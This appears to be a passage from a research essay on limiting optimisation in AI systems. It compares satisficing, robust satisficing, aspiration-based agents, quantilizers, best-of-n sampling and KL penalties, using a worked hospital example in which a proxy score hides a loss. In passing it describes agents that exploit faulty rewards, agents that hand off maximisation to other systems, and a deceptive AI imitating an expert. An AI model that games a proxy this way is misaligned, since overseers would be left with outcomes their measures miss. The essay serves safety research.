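- **Capped utility:** count every outcome above 80 as worth exactly 80, then maximise expected utility.
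- **Probability of success:** maximise the probability of getting at least 80.

The first is Simon's rule in its simplest form. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this definition and describes the intuition, which MIRI shares, that a weaker search is less likely to find a way to cheat the proxy. This is plausible when cheating requires ingenuity. But a system learning to play Coastrunners might discover the circle of boosts before it could finish a race, and a satisficer would then stop searching.

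The threshold rule is incomplete. It divides the options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes.

An agent that follows either of the other two rules is still a maximiser. Artinger and colleagues point out that maximising the probability of success is equivalent to maximising the expected value of Simon's two-valued function. An agent with a capped utility function also maximises that function's expected value. The two rules can lead to different choices. If the good-enough level is 80 and the options are a certain 79 or a 10 per cent chance of 80 and otherwise nothing, an agent with utility capped at 80 takes the 79, while one that maximises the probability of success takes the gamble.

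*Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, from a research project called SatisfIA, defines a maximiser as an agent that takes an objective function and runs an optimisation algorithm to find the action that scores highest on it. Agents using capped utility or the probability of success fit this definition, but an agent that stops at the first acceptable option does not. Because the definition is based on the agent's procedure, it avoids the objection that any behaviour maximises some function and that the label "maximiser" therefore means little.

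The cap removes one kind of extreme behaviour. Without it, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion has an expected utility of 1,000, so the agent prefers it to a certain 80. With the cap, the gamble is worth almost nothing. But the agent may then optimise for the certainty of the result instead of its size. If the target is to treat 80 patients a day, the agent gains nothing from treating an 81st, but it still gains from any increase in the probability of reaching 80. It might hire reserve staff, buy more generators or take nurses from other hospitals to raise that probability from 99 per cent to 99.9 and then to 99.99, because the rule doesn't set a probability that counts as high enough.

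### Ties among the hundred plans

If the hospital sets the level at 80, the 21 plans that score from 80 to 100 are acceptable. If it examines the plans in random order and takes the first acceptable one, it is equally likely to choose any of the 21, and their average score is 90. In case A, where a random plan has the hidden loss, the hospital gets 90 − 10 = 80 on average. In case B, where the top plan has it, the hospital gets 90 − 1,000/21 ≈ 42 on average.

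Suppose the hospital lists all 21 acceptable plans and picks the one with the highest score because it sees no reason not to. This satisfices under the threshold rule, but a maximiser would choose the same plan, and the hospital gets −900 in case B.

| Rule, with a level of 80 | Case A | Case B | Worst position of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable plan, in random order | 80 | 42 | 42 |
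| Acceptable plan with the highest score | 90 | −900 | −900 |
| Acceptable plan with the lowest score | 70 | 80 | −920 |

The protection therefore comes from the random search order, not from the good-enough level. A good search procedure usually looks in the most promising places first, so a more capable agent will tend to find the highest-scoring plans early. It may then take the top plan even while following its rule of stopping at the first acceptable one.

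Ordinary doubt about the scores has the same effect on an agent that maximises the probability of success. If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, plan 80 has a 50 per cent chance of really being worth 80 or more, plan 90 has an 84 per cent chance, and plan 100 has a 98 per cent chance. The plans no longer tie, so the agent takes plan 100. Capping the utility leads to the same choice.

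Simon's strict rule does no better here. If every plan might have the loss, no plan guarantees a satisfactory outcome. Lowering the level until a plan qualifies then leads to the top plan, as maxmin did without randomisation.

The level also matters if the search order is random. At a level of 99, only two plans qualify, and the hospital averages −400.5 in case B. At a level of 56, the hospital draws from the same 45 plans as random maxmin and gets the same results. Raising the level improves the average score but leaves fewer harmless plans, so the bad plan is 1 of 21 acceptable plans at a level of 80, compared with 1 of 100 when every plan is acceptable. Even so, searching at random with a level of 80 beats maximising the proxy on average if the hospital gives case B more than about a 1 per cent chance of being true.

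### Whether settling for less is rational

Philosophers disagree about whether satisficing is rational in itself or only as a way to save effort. Michael Slote takes the first view. In one of his examples, a dying man in a fairy tale is given a wish and asks that his family be comfortably well off, although he could have made them richer and would have preferred that. Slote considers this choice rational and compares it with morality, which many people think allows an act that is good enough even if it isn't the best.

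Byron explains why critics find this puzzling. Suppose someone has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz, and on balance prefers the Zinfandel now. If that preference already takes account of every reason for choosing either wine, there seems to be no reason left to open the Shiraz. The Shiraz is satisfactory, but so is the Zinfandel. A defender of Slote can reply that rationality requires people only to meet a minimum standard, not to bring about whatever they most prefer.

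Others defend satisficing as a form of moderation, which people have long considered a virtue. The philosopher David Schmidtz objects that someone who finds three dozen cookies satisfactory isn't moderate, while a maximiser might stop after a few because getting more would take too much time. Designers face the same problem, because an agent that stops at a target won't be moderate if the target is excessive.

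The effort-saving view is less controversial. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, distinguish searching for options one at a time from choosing among options already in view. Simon's argument concerns the search, where looking further takes time and money. Slote also defends settling for less when a better option is already available. Defenders of maximising can accept Simon's rule as a way to maximise within limits of time and money, but they reject Slote's view.

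The objection about the wine is much weaker when the ranking comes from a proxy, because a proxy score, by definition, leaves out some of the reasons for a choice that a preference may take into account. Someone who suspects that plans with very high scores involve losses the proxy doesn't measure has a reason to pass over the top plan, even if finding it takes no effort. This is a third justification for satisficing, besides saving effort and Slote's view that good enough is enough. But it is open to Armstrong's challenge to put the suspicion into the utility function and maximise.

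### Known risks and unknown ones

Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than sixty years of research on satisficing and concluded that its value depends on what the decision-maker knows. When the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, the decision-maker can in principle calculate the best choice, and satisficing usually does worse. The main exceptions involve searching. Suppose an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the best chance of hiring the best one. The optimal strategy is to reject about the first 37 per cent, take the best of them as the aspiration level, and hire the next candidate who exceeds it.

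Under uncertainty, when nobody can list all the possible outcomes, simple rules often do as well as complicated ones or better. Artinger and colleagues explain this by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the error that would remain on average if someone fitted the same model to many different samples. Variance comes from the model's sensitivity to the particular sample. A complicated model may have little bias but high variance, because it has many quantities to estimate. A simple rule may have more bias but make up for it with lower variance.

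For example, some marketing staff predict a repeat purchase only if the customer's last purchase was recent enough. Across 60 datasets from many fields, this kind of rule was the best single method of predicting future events, ahead of logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning method. In another comparison, on 63 datasets, simple rules did well when data were scarce but lost their advantage as the samples grew. Research on investment portfolios also shows that a simple rule can do about as well as more complex methods for a long time.

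These results give good reason to distrust a complicated model fitted to little data, but weaker evidence that satisficing prevents Goodhart failures. The researchers could check predictions against what happened, whereas in a Goodhart failure the measure of success leaves out the loss. Many of the rules they tested also use a threshold to make a prediction rather than to end a search for better plans.

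### Robust satisficing

An agent can also use a good-enough level to decide how much error it can tolerate. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, recommend this approach, called robust satisficing, when people can't assign meaningful probabilities. It uses info-gap decision theory, which Ben-Haim developed, and has four steps:

1. Make the best available estimate of how each option will turn out.
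2. Decide what outcome would be good enough.
3. For each option, find the largest error in the estimate that would still leave the outcome good enough. This is the option's robustness.
4. Choose the option with the greatest robustness.

Suppose a hospital is comparing two rotas. The first treats 100 patients a day with all staff present and ten fewer for each absent nurse. The second treats 80 with all staff present but only two fewer for each absence. If the hospital needs to treat at least 60 patients, the first rota can tolerate four absences and the second can tolerate ten, so the second is better. If it needs to treat 78, the first can tolerate two absences and the second only one, so the first is better. The choice changes at a target of 75 patients, where the calculated limit is 2.5 absences for both rotas. A more demanding target leaves less room for error and may favour a different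 option.

Schwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a student choosing a college for its field biology. Brown is a more robust choice than Swarthmore if more of its biologists could leave, or the student's interests could change more, before it became unsatisfactory. Someone saving for retirement might ask which investments would provide a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, rather than which will earn the most.

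Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a robust satisficer is "still trying to maximize something", namely confidence in a good-enough outcome. They say this doesn't require probabilities, because the student can count how many biologists could leave without estimating how likely any of them is to go. They also distinguish their rule from preparing for the worst case, which people sometimes can't describe. But comparing different kinds of error requires a common scale. For instance, the student must decide whether losing two biologists is a larger change than developing an interest in music.

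Mogensen and Thorstad examine a related method, Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy. Analysts simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. One study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. Supporters recommend the method because they distrust any single set of probabilities.

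Mogensen and Thorstad mainly worry that the method brings probabilities back in unnoticed. To say that one policy succeeds in more futures than another, the analyst needs some way to measure how large a set of futures is, and counting each future equally looks like giving each the same probability. An early paper on robustness made this connection explicit. Its criterion is equivalent to assigning equal probabilities and maximising expected utility, with a utility of 1 for acceptable outcomes and 0 for others, which is the same as maximising the probability of success.

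They consider a reply for the version of the method that counts sets of probabilities instead of futures, but they are unsure how convincing it is. The reply is that if the evidence doesn't single out any set as correct, the weights attached to the sets are not probabilities of being correct. This doesn't help the version that counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

They also ask why a robust policy should be satisfactory, rather than optimal, in as many cases as possible. They answer with voting theory, treating each set of probabilities as a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of the voters prefer a combined policy and 40 per cent prefer a tax. If each voter names only a favourite, splitting the combined policy into two similar versions may split its support 30–30, so the tax wins. If voters can approve every satisfactory policy, those who approve of one version will probably approve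 of the other, so the split doesn't help the tax.

This defence works only if the standard for approval is fixed. Robust Decision Making usually measures each policy against the best one available in each future, so adding a policy can change which others count as satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed level, particularly for avoiding catastrophes, since an unavoidable catastrophe is just as bad as an avoidable one. They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing. Voting methods that don't use a satisfactory level might work even better, and policies for the distant future have no track record by which to judge the method.

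The hundred-plan example shows how much the result depends on which models the hospital uses. Suppose the hospital treats the scores as its best estimates and asks how much too high each score could be before the plan's true utility fell below 80. The top plan has the largest margin, 20, so the hospital chooses it and gets −900 in case B. Now suppose the hospital uses case A and case B as its two models and wants an expected true utility of at least 80 in both. The top plan fails in case B, and plans below 90 fail in case A. Choosing at random from plans 90 to 99 gives an expected true utility of 84.5 in case A and 94.5 in case B. The good result comes from including a model in which the top plan is bad, as it did when the hospital maximised expected utility.

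Another problem arises when several options are robustly satisfactory. A rule that permits any of them may permit one that is worse than another in every future considered. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robustness as a minimum requirement and then ruling out options that are dominated in this way. This seems sensible if the set of models is good. But if true utility rises with the proxy score in every model, the plan with the highest score dominates all the others, and the hospital will again be maximising the proxy.

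### Agents that aim for a target

The SatisfIA project, whose members include Jobst Heitzig, goes further than stopping at a threshold. *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* argues that it may be impossible to write down any objective that an advanced AI system could safely maximise. The project therefore studies agents whose tasks are constraints, called aspirations, such as bringing a spacecraft within a certain distance of a given point.

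*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected value of one variable equal to a target. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend this to target ranges and several variables. An aspiration might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

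The agent uses a model of how its actions affect the world to work out which expected totals it can still achieve. It then picks an action and randomises between that action and others so that the expected total equals the target. Suppose the target is 80, the action the agent favours has an expected total of 90, and another action has an expected total of 50. Taking the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4 gives 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80. After each step the agent sets a new target for the situation it has reached, so that the possible results still average out to the original target.

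With several variables, the agent approximates the range of achievable totals using a few reference policies. For two variables, it needs three policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent fulfils its aspiration if the target overlaps this triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and that suitable reference policies exist for any achievable target. The proof assumes that the model of the world is correct and covers only the variables in the aspiration, so it doesn't rule out hidden losses in other variables.

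If the target range runs from 80 up to the highest achievable total, the agent begins as a satisficer. But the algorithm can narrow the range as it runs, and the narrower range may exclude the maximum. The agent then avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. It could still get another system to maximise something on its behalf, a possibility the project leaves aside for now.

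Many policies usually fulfil the same aspiration, so Dima and colleagues use further criteria to choose among them. The agent might prefer actions that make the total less variable, stay close to what people normally do (as measured by KL divergence), or avoid situations from which a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against simply minimising such a criterion, since that would be another form of full optimisation. Instead, the agent chooses at random, with higher probabilities for actions that appear safer. They add that random choice may itself be a safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This depends on harmful actions being rare among those that fulfil the aspiration.

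The choice between these criteria matters a lot for the hospital. Suppose its target is an expected score of exactly 80. It could use plan 80 every time, draw evenly from plans 60 to 100, or toss a coin between plans 60 and 100. All three policies meet the target and give 70 in case A. In case B they give 80, about 56 and −420 respectively. If the hospital prefers less variable scores, it will choose plan 80, which gives −920 if that plan has the loss. If it prefers to stay close to ordinary practice, it will spread its choice over many plans, which limits the damage wherever the loss is.

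## Sampling at random from the best ordinary actions

The random order of the hospital's search, rather than the level it had set, protected it when it stopped at a good-enough plan. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is built around random choice. Instead of setting a good-enough level, it picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions, and the size of that fraction limits how much harm a hidden loss can do.

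### The algorithm

A quantilizer needs a proxy, a base distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It works in four steps:

1. Take the base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a competent person, would choose each action.
2. Rank the actions by their expected proxy utility.
3. Go down the ranking, keeping actions until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last action would push the total above q, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
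4. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities kept.

Suppose a hospital's managers would choose plan A 5 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent, C 35 per cent and D 50 per cent, and the proxy ranks the plans from A (best) to D (worst). With q at 0.2, the quantilizer keeps the top 20 per cent of this distribution, which includes all of A and B and 5 of C's 35 percentage points. It then picks A with a probability of 25 per cent, B with 50 per cent and C with 25 per cent. With q at 1, it uses the managers' own probabilities. As q shrinks towards zero, it ends up always picking A, like a maximiser limited to plans the managers might choose.

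MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. If every plan has the same base probability and 21 per cent of plans score at least 80, drawing at random from the top 21 per cent is the same as searching in random order for a plan that scores at least 80. But if the scores change so that only two plans score at least 80, the satisficer draws from those two, while the quantilizer still draws from the top 21 per cent.

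The fraction q is a share of the total probability, not of the number of options. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, asks whether a clever agent could produce thousands of versions of one dangerous action, much as the commenter's children try to earn points for eating new foods by making trivial changes to old ones. This wouldn't help the agent if the base distribution describes what people do, because the versions' combined probability would only be the chance that a person takes any of them. It would matter if someone listed the options and gave each the same probability. If the hospital's list included 49 trivial variants of the top plan, all of the top 45 entries would have the hidden loss in case B.

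*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of randomness that fails for this reason. One action leads to a good state with a reward of just under 1. Many other actions lead to a worthless state whose reward sensor wrongly shows 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally tries a random one spends nearly all its time in the worthless state, because most random actions lead there too. An agent that picks at random among the high-reward states rather than among the actions spends only half its time in the worthless state.

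### The limit on expected hidden loss

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The kept probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer divides each of them by q to make the total 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

With q at 0.1, an action that people take once in 10,000 times has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. Now let L(a) be the hidden loss of action a, and suppose that it is never negative. Then

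Σ Q(a) × L(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × L(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden loss, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden loss of ordinary behaviour. Drawing from the top 10 per cent of actions therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and drawing from the top 1 per cent does at most 100 times. The argument holds for every non-negative L, so nobody has to describe the hidden loss.

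Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples. But the limit applies to the average, so a particular pick can still be rotten.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score while offering the same protection. Suppose a rule P takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If that action has a hidden loss of 1 and every other action has none, then P's expected hidden loss is more than 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. A rule that offers the protection for every possible hidden loss must therefore keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score within those limits because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as its limit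 allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

A quantilizer relies only on the proxy being reliable on average, which gives a maximiser no protection. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine developers who can ensure that an AI system's values match human values to within a small tolerance, except in a small share β of the situations they sample. If situations vary continuously, then for any tolerance and β, however small, some value function passes this test and still leads to the worst possible outcome under enough optimisation. They prove this by adding a thin spike to the human value function at the worst situation. They acknowledge that such a function is unnatural, and that they have shown only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it.

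A quantilizer that uses the developers' sample as its base distribution picks a mismatched situation with probability at most β/q. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.01, β is 0.001 and q is 0.05. The expected hidden loss is then at most 0.01 + 0.001/0.05 = 0.03, even with the spike. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as a possible way forward.

### A maximiser facing an opponent

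Taylor derives the same rule from a different starting point in *Another view of quantilizers*. Suppose the agent knows only that, on average over the base distribution, the proxy overstates true utility by at most k. An imaginary opponent then distributes the hidden losses to do as much harm as possible within that limit. The opponent's best move is to put the whole loss on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to the base distribution. If the agent takes that action r times as often as the base distribution does, it loses k × r on average, so it can be sure of

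expected proxy utility − k × r

For any r, the agent gets the highest expected score by quantilising with q = 1/r. It then only needs to find the r with the best guarantee. If that guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the agent does nothing.

The quantilizer is therefore also a maximiser, one that applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule to a set of possible utility functions. This narrows the dispute between limiting the search and modelling the uncertainty. Taylor can also meet Armstrong's challenge to state the information a cautious rule relies on. The agent knows a limit on the average hidden loss and the distribution to which that limit applies, but nothing about where the losses are. An agent that also knows where losses tend to occur would waste that knowledge by quantilising.

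The quantilizer still doesn't maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense, because its guarantee depends on choosing at random. Researchers writing for Forethought, a research organisation, propose making AI systems cautious by giving them utility functions with diminishing returns. When a reader asked about quantilizers, one of the researchers replied that their own approach has the advantage of being compatible with expected utility maximisation.

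Whether to quantilise therefore depends on whether the imaginary opponent is a good model of the problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomness achieves nothing if the false rewards are in random places, as in case A. They compare quantilisation to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on randomly ordered lists but slow on certain other orderings. Programmers often shuffle a list before sorting it because they can't count on the order being random. False rewards may not be randomly placed either. When an agent exploits a faulty reward, the faulty states tend to be the ones it prefers, which would be very unlikely if they were in random places.

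In the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end*, one contributor gives a reason for this pattern. An agent that maximises true utility plus an error also selects for large errors, so it may be simplest to treat the error as if an enemy controlled it. The contributor isn't entirely happy with this argument and hopes someone will find a better one.

Many other cautious rules have a similar justification. A commenter on Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) observes that almost any method of restraining an agent is the best reply to some imaginary opponent. For example, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies the imaginary opponent from robust control to an agent's beliefs about a reward. If those beliefs follow a normal distribution, the agent's best reply is to subtract a multiple of the variance from each estimated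 reward. An agent that only made this subtraction would still pick a single top option. A worst-case proof is therefore not enough reason to quantilise. The designer also has to believe the proof's particular assumption about hidden losses.

### The hundred plans

Every plan in the hundred-plan example has the same base probability, so a quantilizer draws from the top 100q plans with equal probability. Their average score is 100.5 − 50q. In case A, the expected hidden loss is 10 whatever the hospital does. In case B, the quantilizer picks the bad top plan with probability 1/(100q), so the hospital gets

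100.5 − 50q − 10/q

| Fraction q | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 51.2 |
| 0.45 | 68 | 55.8 |
| 0.2 | 80.5 | 40.5 |
| 0.1 | 85.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.01 (maximising) | 90 | −900 |

The case B figures are also the guarantees, because a hidden loss anywhere else on the list would do no more harm. The best guarantee is about 55.8, at q = 0.45. Random maxmin produced the same figure because it solves the same problem. But to calculate this guarantee, the hospital only needs to know that hidden losses average 10 per plan in ordinary practice. One loss of 1,000 and ten losses of 100 give the same q and guarantee.

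With q at 0.45, this protection lowers the score by 22 points in case A, so quantilising is better than maximising on average if case B is more than about 2.3 per cent likely. Even so, if case B is true, the hospital has a 1 in 45 chance of drawing the bad plan and scoring at least 900 points less than it could expect from any other plan on its list.

### When hidden gains spoil the guarantee

So far, the proxy could only overstate true utility. Carey asks what happens if it can understate it as well. In what he calls a robust reward problem, the agent knows the explicit reward and the base distribution, which comes from human demonstrations, and has to do well whatever the implicit reward turns out to be. The demonstrations are k-adequate if the implicit reward averages at least −k across them. The thought is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then demonstrate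 it. Carey proves that the rule with the best guarantee depends on whether hidden gains and losses have limits:

| Known limits | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| A limit on hidden gains but not on losses | Quantilising |
| A limit on hidden losses but not on gains | Maximising or copying, whichever has the better guarantee |
| No limit on either | Copying |

Hidden gains cause trouble because k is a net figure, so a large gain on an action the agent neglects can offset losses on the actions it favours. Suppose a plan can be at most 1,000 worse than its score but better by any amount. Each of the top 45 plans could then have a hidden loss of 1,000 while plan 1 has a hidden gain of 44,000. The average hidden loss is still 10, so copying gives 40.5, but quantilising with q at 0.45 gives 78 − 1,000 = −922, which is worse than the −900 from maximising.

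If no hidden gain can exceed c, the guarantee survives in a weaker form:

average score of the kept actions − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

When k and c are both 10, the hospital's best fraction rises from 0.45 to about 0.63, and its guarantee falls from 55.8 to about 47, which is still better than copying. With no hidden gains and a single hidden loss, some fraction between the two extremes has the best guarantee when the loss is between 1 and about 5,000. The hospital should maximise if the loss is smaller than that and copy if it is larger.

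A limit on hidden gains seems reasonable for a rota, which can be only so much better than we would judge from the number of patients treated. It is less obviously reasonable for an agent with wide influence. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor worries that many everyday actions may be like this, because small choices can later have enormous good or bad consequences. These may cancel out in ordinary behaviour, but a quantilizer could keep most of the harm and lose the benefit.

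Carey also explains why a simpler blend of copying and maximising can't replace random sampling. A designer might add a bonus for ordinariness to each action's proxy score and have the agent take the action with the highest total. The agent will then usually settle on one action, which may have all of the hidden loss. The hospital's plans are all equally ordinary, so the bonus doesn't change their ranking and the hospital still takes the plan with the highest proxy score.

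### Choosing the fraction

Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone is supposed to estimate the average hidden loss or decide how much risk to accept. If the average hidden loss k is known, the rest is easy. For the hundred plans, the guarantee is 100.5 − 50q − k/q, which is highest at

q = √(k / 50)

If the hidden loss is four times as large, the fraction should therefore be twice as large. Everitt and colleagues find a similar rule for an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 and can stay in any state. If a share p of the states have false rewards, they recommend choosing at random from the states with a reward of at least 1 − √p. When p is 0.1 per cent, the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent falls short of the maximum reward by at most about 0.06, whereas a maximiser could fall short by nearly 1. Their proof assumes that at least a share √p of the states reach the threshold.

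Estimating k is harder. Gillen suggests measuring how well the proxy predicts true value on ordinary examples set aside for testing, then calculating the strongest optimisation that this reliability justifies. Statistical theory can turn the test results into an upper limit on the average error, but only for examples like those in the test, and only if people can judge the true value of each one.

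When losses are rare but severe, these tests need many trials. A trial of 20 random plans would probably miss the bad one, and the hospital would then set k to zero and maximise. To be 95 per cent confident that k is below 10, when a single loss could be as large as 1,000, it would need to try about 300 randomly chosen plans without a loss. Theoretical limits, on the other hand, can be much too cautious. Gillen cites one for a system that recognises handwritten digits, which puts the error rate at no more than about 16 per cent when the real rate is about 1.8 per cent.

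Overestimating k usually does less damage than underestimating it. If k is really 1 but the hospital assumes 9, it chooses a fraction of 0.42 and can be sure of only 77 points instead of 86. If k is really 10 but the hospital assumes 1, it chooses a fraction of 0.14 and can be sure of only 22 points instead of 56.

Experience will also tempt people to choose too small a fraction. Demski and Garrabrant describe how lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. In case B, a hospital that lowers q from 0.45 to 0.1 still avoids the bad plan nine times out of ten. On those occasions its results average 95, compared with 77.5 before, so the change looks like a success. A commenter on Gillen's proposal expects people to keep allowing a little more optimisation for this reason. Gillen hopes they will be less inclined to change a calculated fraction than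 one picked by hand.

Armstrong doubts that a suitable fraction always exists. If q is too large, the quantilizer includes too many mediocre actions. If q is too small, every remaining action may have a large hidden loss, as would happen at q = 0.1 if the top ten plans were all bad. If every high-scoring action has a large hidden loss, no fraction helps, because the proxy is terrible.

He considers drawing instead from all actions that score within a few per cent of the maximum. This would exclude mediocre actions, but it could leave only a few extreme ones. He also suggests designing the task so that a safe way to do it is certain to exist. For example, the designers could ask an AI system for a single paperclip, give it no credit for more, and leave simple wire-bending tools within its reach. If one safe plan scores well, many similar plans probably do too, and a random draw is likely to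 find one of them. The designers would still have to be right that the plan is safe.

### Finding a base distribution to trust

How well a quantilizer limits harm depends on the base distribution. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. One of the four possible settings makes two trains collide, and the agent's faulty values rank it first. If the base distribution gives each setting the same probability, a quantilizer with q at 0.25 always causes the crash, and one with q at 0.5 causes it half the time. If the base distribution instead describes human signallers, who choose that setting once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 causes the crash at most once in 100,000 times.

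For this reason, the usual proposal is to base the distribution on human behaviour. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making another fatal disease more common. People would almost never choose this, so a quantilizer that imitates them is unlikely to choose it either, however highly the proxy scores it. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* treats the base distribution more generally, as marking out the region where the proxy is reliable, with human choices as one example.

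Nobody can write down the probability of everything a person might do, so designers would probably have to train a model to imitate people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a language model how a good person would carry out a task. The model might imitate someone who mistakenly believes they are good. Asking how an exceptionally capable person would do it would produce more useful answers, but also more dangerous ones, such as an invention with harmful side effects that its inventor didn't foresee. Very rare outputs might not be human-like, and could imitate a deceptive AI system posing as an expert.

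According to the same essay, quantilising probably adds little to such a model. Drawing from the top thousandth of its answers requires generating and scoring about 1,000 of them, which is equivalent to halving the range of possible answers only ten times. The essay suggests that a larger model with more training may be a better use of the computing power. A commenter replies that quantilising is meant to be safer than other ways of getting better results, not safer than plain imitation. The commenter is more worried that the imitated behaviour was never safe.

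Ordinary actions can also achieve only so much. A contributor to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* thinks the approach is fine for stacking blocks but not for curing cancer, because a cure would require an action people are very unlikely to take. If one person in a million would think of a successful plan, q has to be close to one in a million for the quantilizer to have a good chance of picking it. The limit on harm is then a million times the hidden loss of ordinary behaviour, which is too high to offer much protection. An agent could instead take many moderately good steps in a row, but Taylor's guarantee for a single choice doesn't carry over to a series of them.

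### Cutting off the top

If the highest-scoring actions are the most suspicious, it seems odd to leave them in the draw. The person who started that discussion asks why a quantilizer doesn't choose between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or simply take the action at the 99th. For the hospital, these alternatives give the following results:

| Rule | Case A | Case B | Worst position of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
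| Draw from plans 56 to 100 | 68 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Draw from plans 56 to 99 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 54.8 |
| Draw from plans 90 to 99 | 84.5 | 94.5 | −5.5 |
| Take plan 99 | 89 | 99 | −901 |

An ordinary quantilizer keeps the top plan because it has no information about where the loss is. Leaving that plan out lowers the average score slightly and makes every other plan slightly more likely, so an opponent could do a little more harm by moving the loss to one of them. But the hospital gives up only one point of its guarantee and gains almost 22 points in case B. Anyone with even a modest reason to suspect the top plan should therefore leave it out. Taking plan 99 every time is much riskier, because it removes the randomness that protected the hospital.

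Excluding the top-ranked actions also helps less if actions further down the ranking cause losses too. Another reader of *Explained Simply* proposed drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, and a commenter replied that in most cases the lower band would also contain bad actions.

If the agent knows only that the proxy's average error is below some limit, the best rule is always an ordinary quantilizer. Gillen instead assumes that the agent has a probability distribution over the true value of each action and a limit on how misleading these distributions are on average. Gillen shows that the best rule then sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring actions, because their estimated values are too uncertain.

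An agent that knew the exact distributions of true utility and error could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile, instead of choosing at random. The contributor who describes this warns that small mistakes about the distributions can considerably change the result of this calculation.

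## Limiting how far a learned system is optimised

Developers of language models face the hospital's problem with far more options, because a model can answer a prompt in an astronomical number of ways. Nobody can write down the true utility of each answer, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the base distribution comes from the language model before this optimisation, usually called the base model. Developers can then pick high-scoring answers from the base model or use reinforcement learning to make such answers more likely. Either way, they usually limit how far the optimisation goes.

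### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe it as one of the most widely used ways to apply a reward model without further training. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure.

The method can return an answer only if that answer appears among the n draws. If each draw has a probability γ(a) of producing answer a, the chance that a appears at least once is at most n × γ(a). So no answer can become more than n times as likely as it was:

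Q(a) ≤ n × γ(a)

A quantilizer with a fraction of 1/n has the same limit, so best-of-n shares its guarantee on the expected hidden loss.

The quantilizer gets a higher average score for the same limit, because best-of-n sometimes draws only poor options. The top half of the hundred plans averages 75.5, while the better of two random plans averages 67.2. In case B, where the top plan has the hidden loss, best-of-2 picks that plan with probability 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent, so the hospital gets 67.2 − 19.9 ≈ 47 on average.

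| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilise, q = 0.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 |
| Best-of-2 | 57.2 | 47.3 |
| Quantilise, q = 0.1 | 85.5 | −4.5 |
| Best-of-10 | 81.4 | −4.2 |
| Best-of-100 | 89.4 | −535 |

No other n does better than 2 in case B. But best-of-n is easier to use than a quantilizer, because nobody has to work out which score marks the top tenth of all possible answers.

### KL penalties and early stopping

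Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To keep the trained model near its starting point, developers usually subtract a penalty from the average score:

average score − λ × KL(trained model, base model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If training finds the best solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to

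base probability × e^(score / λ)

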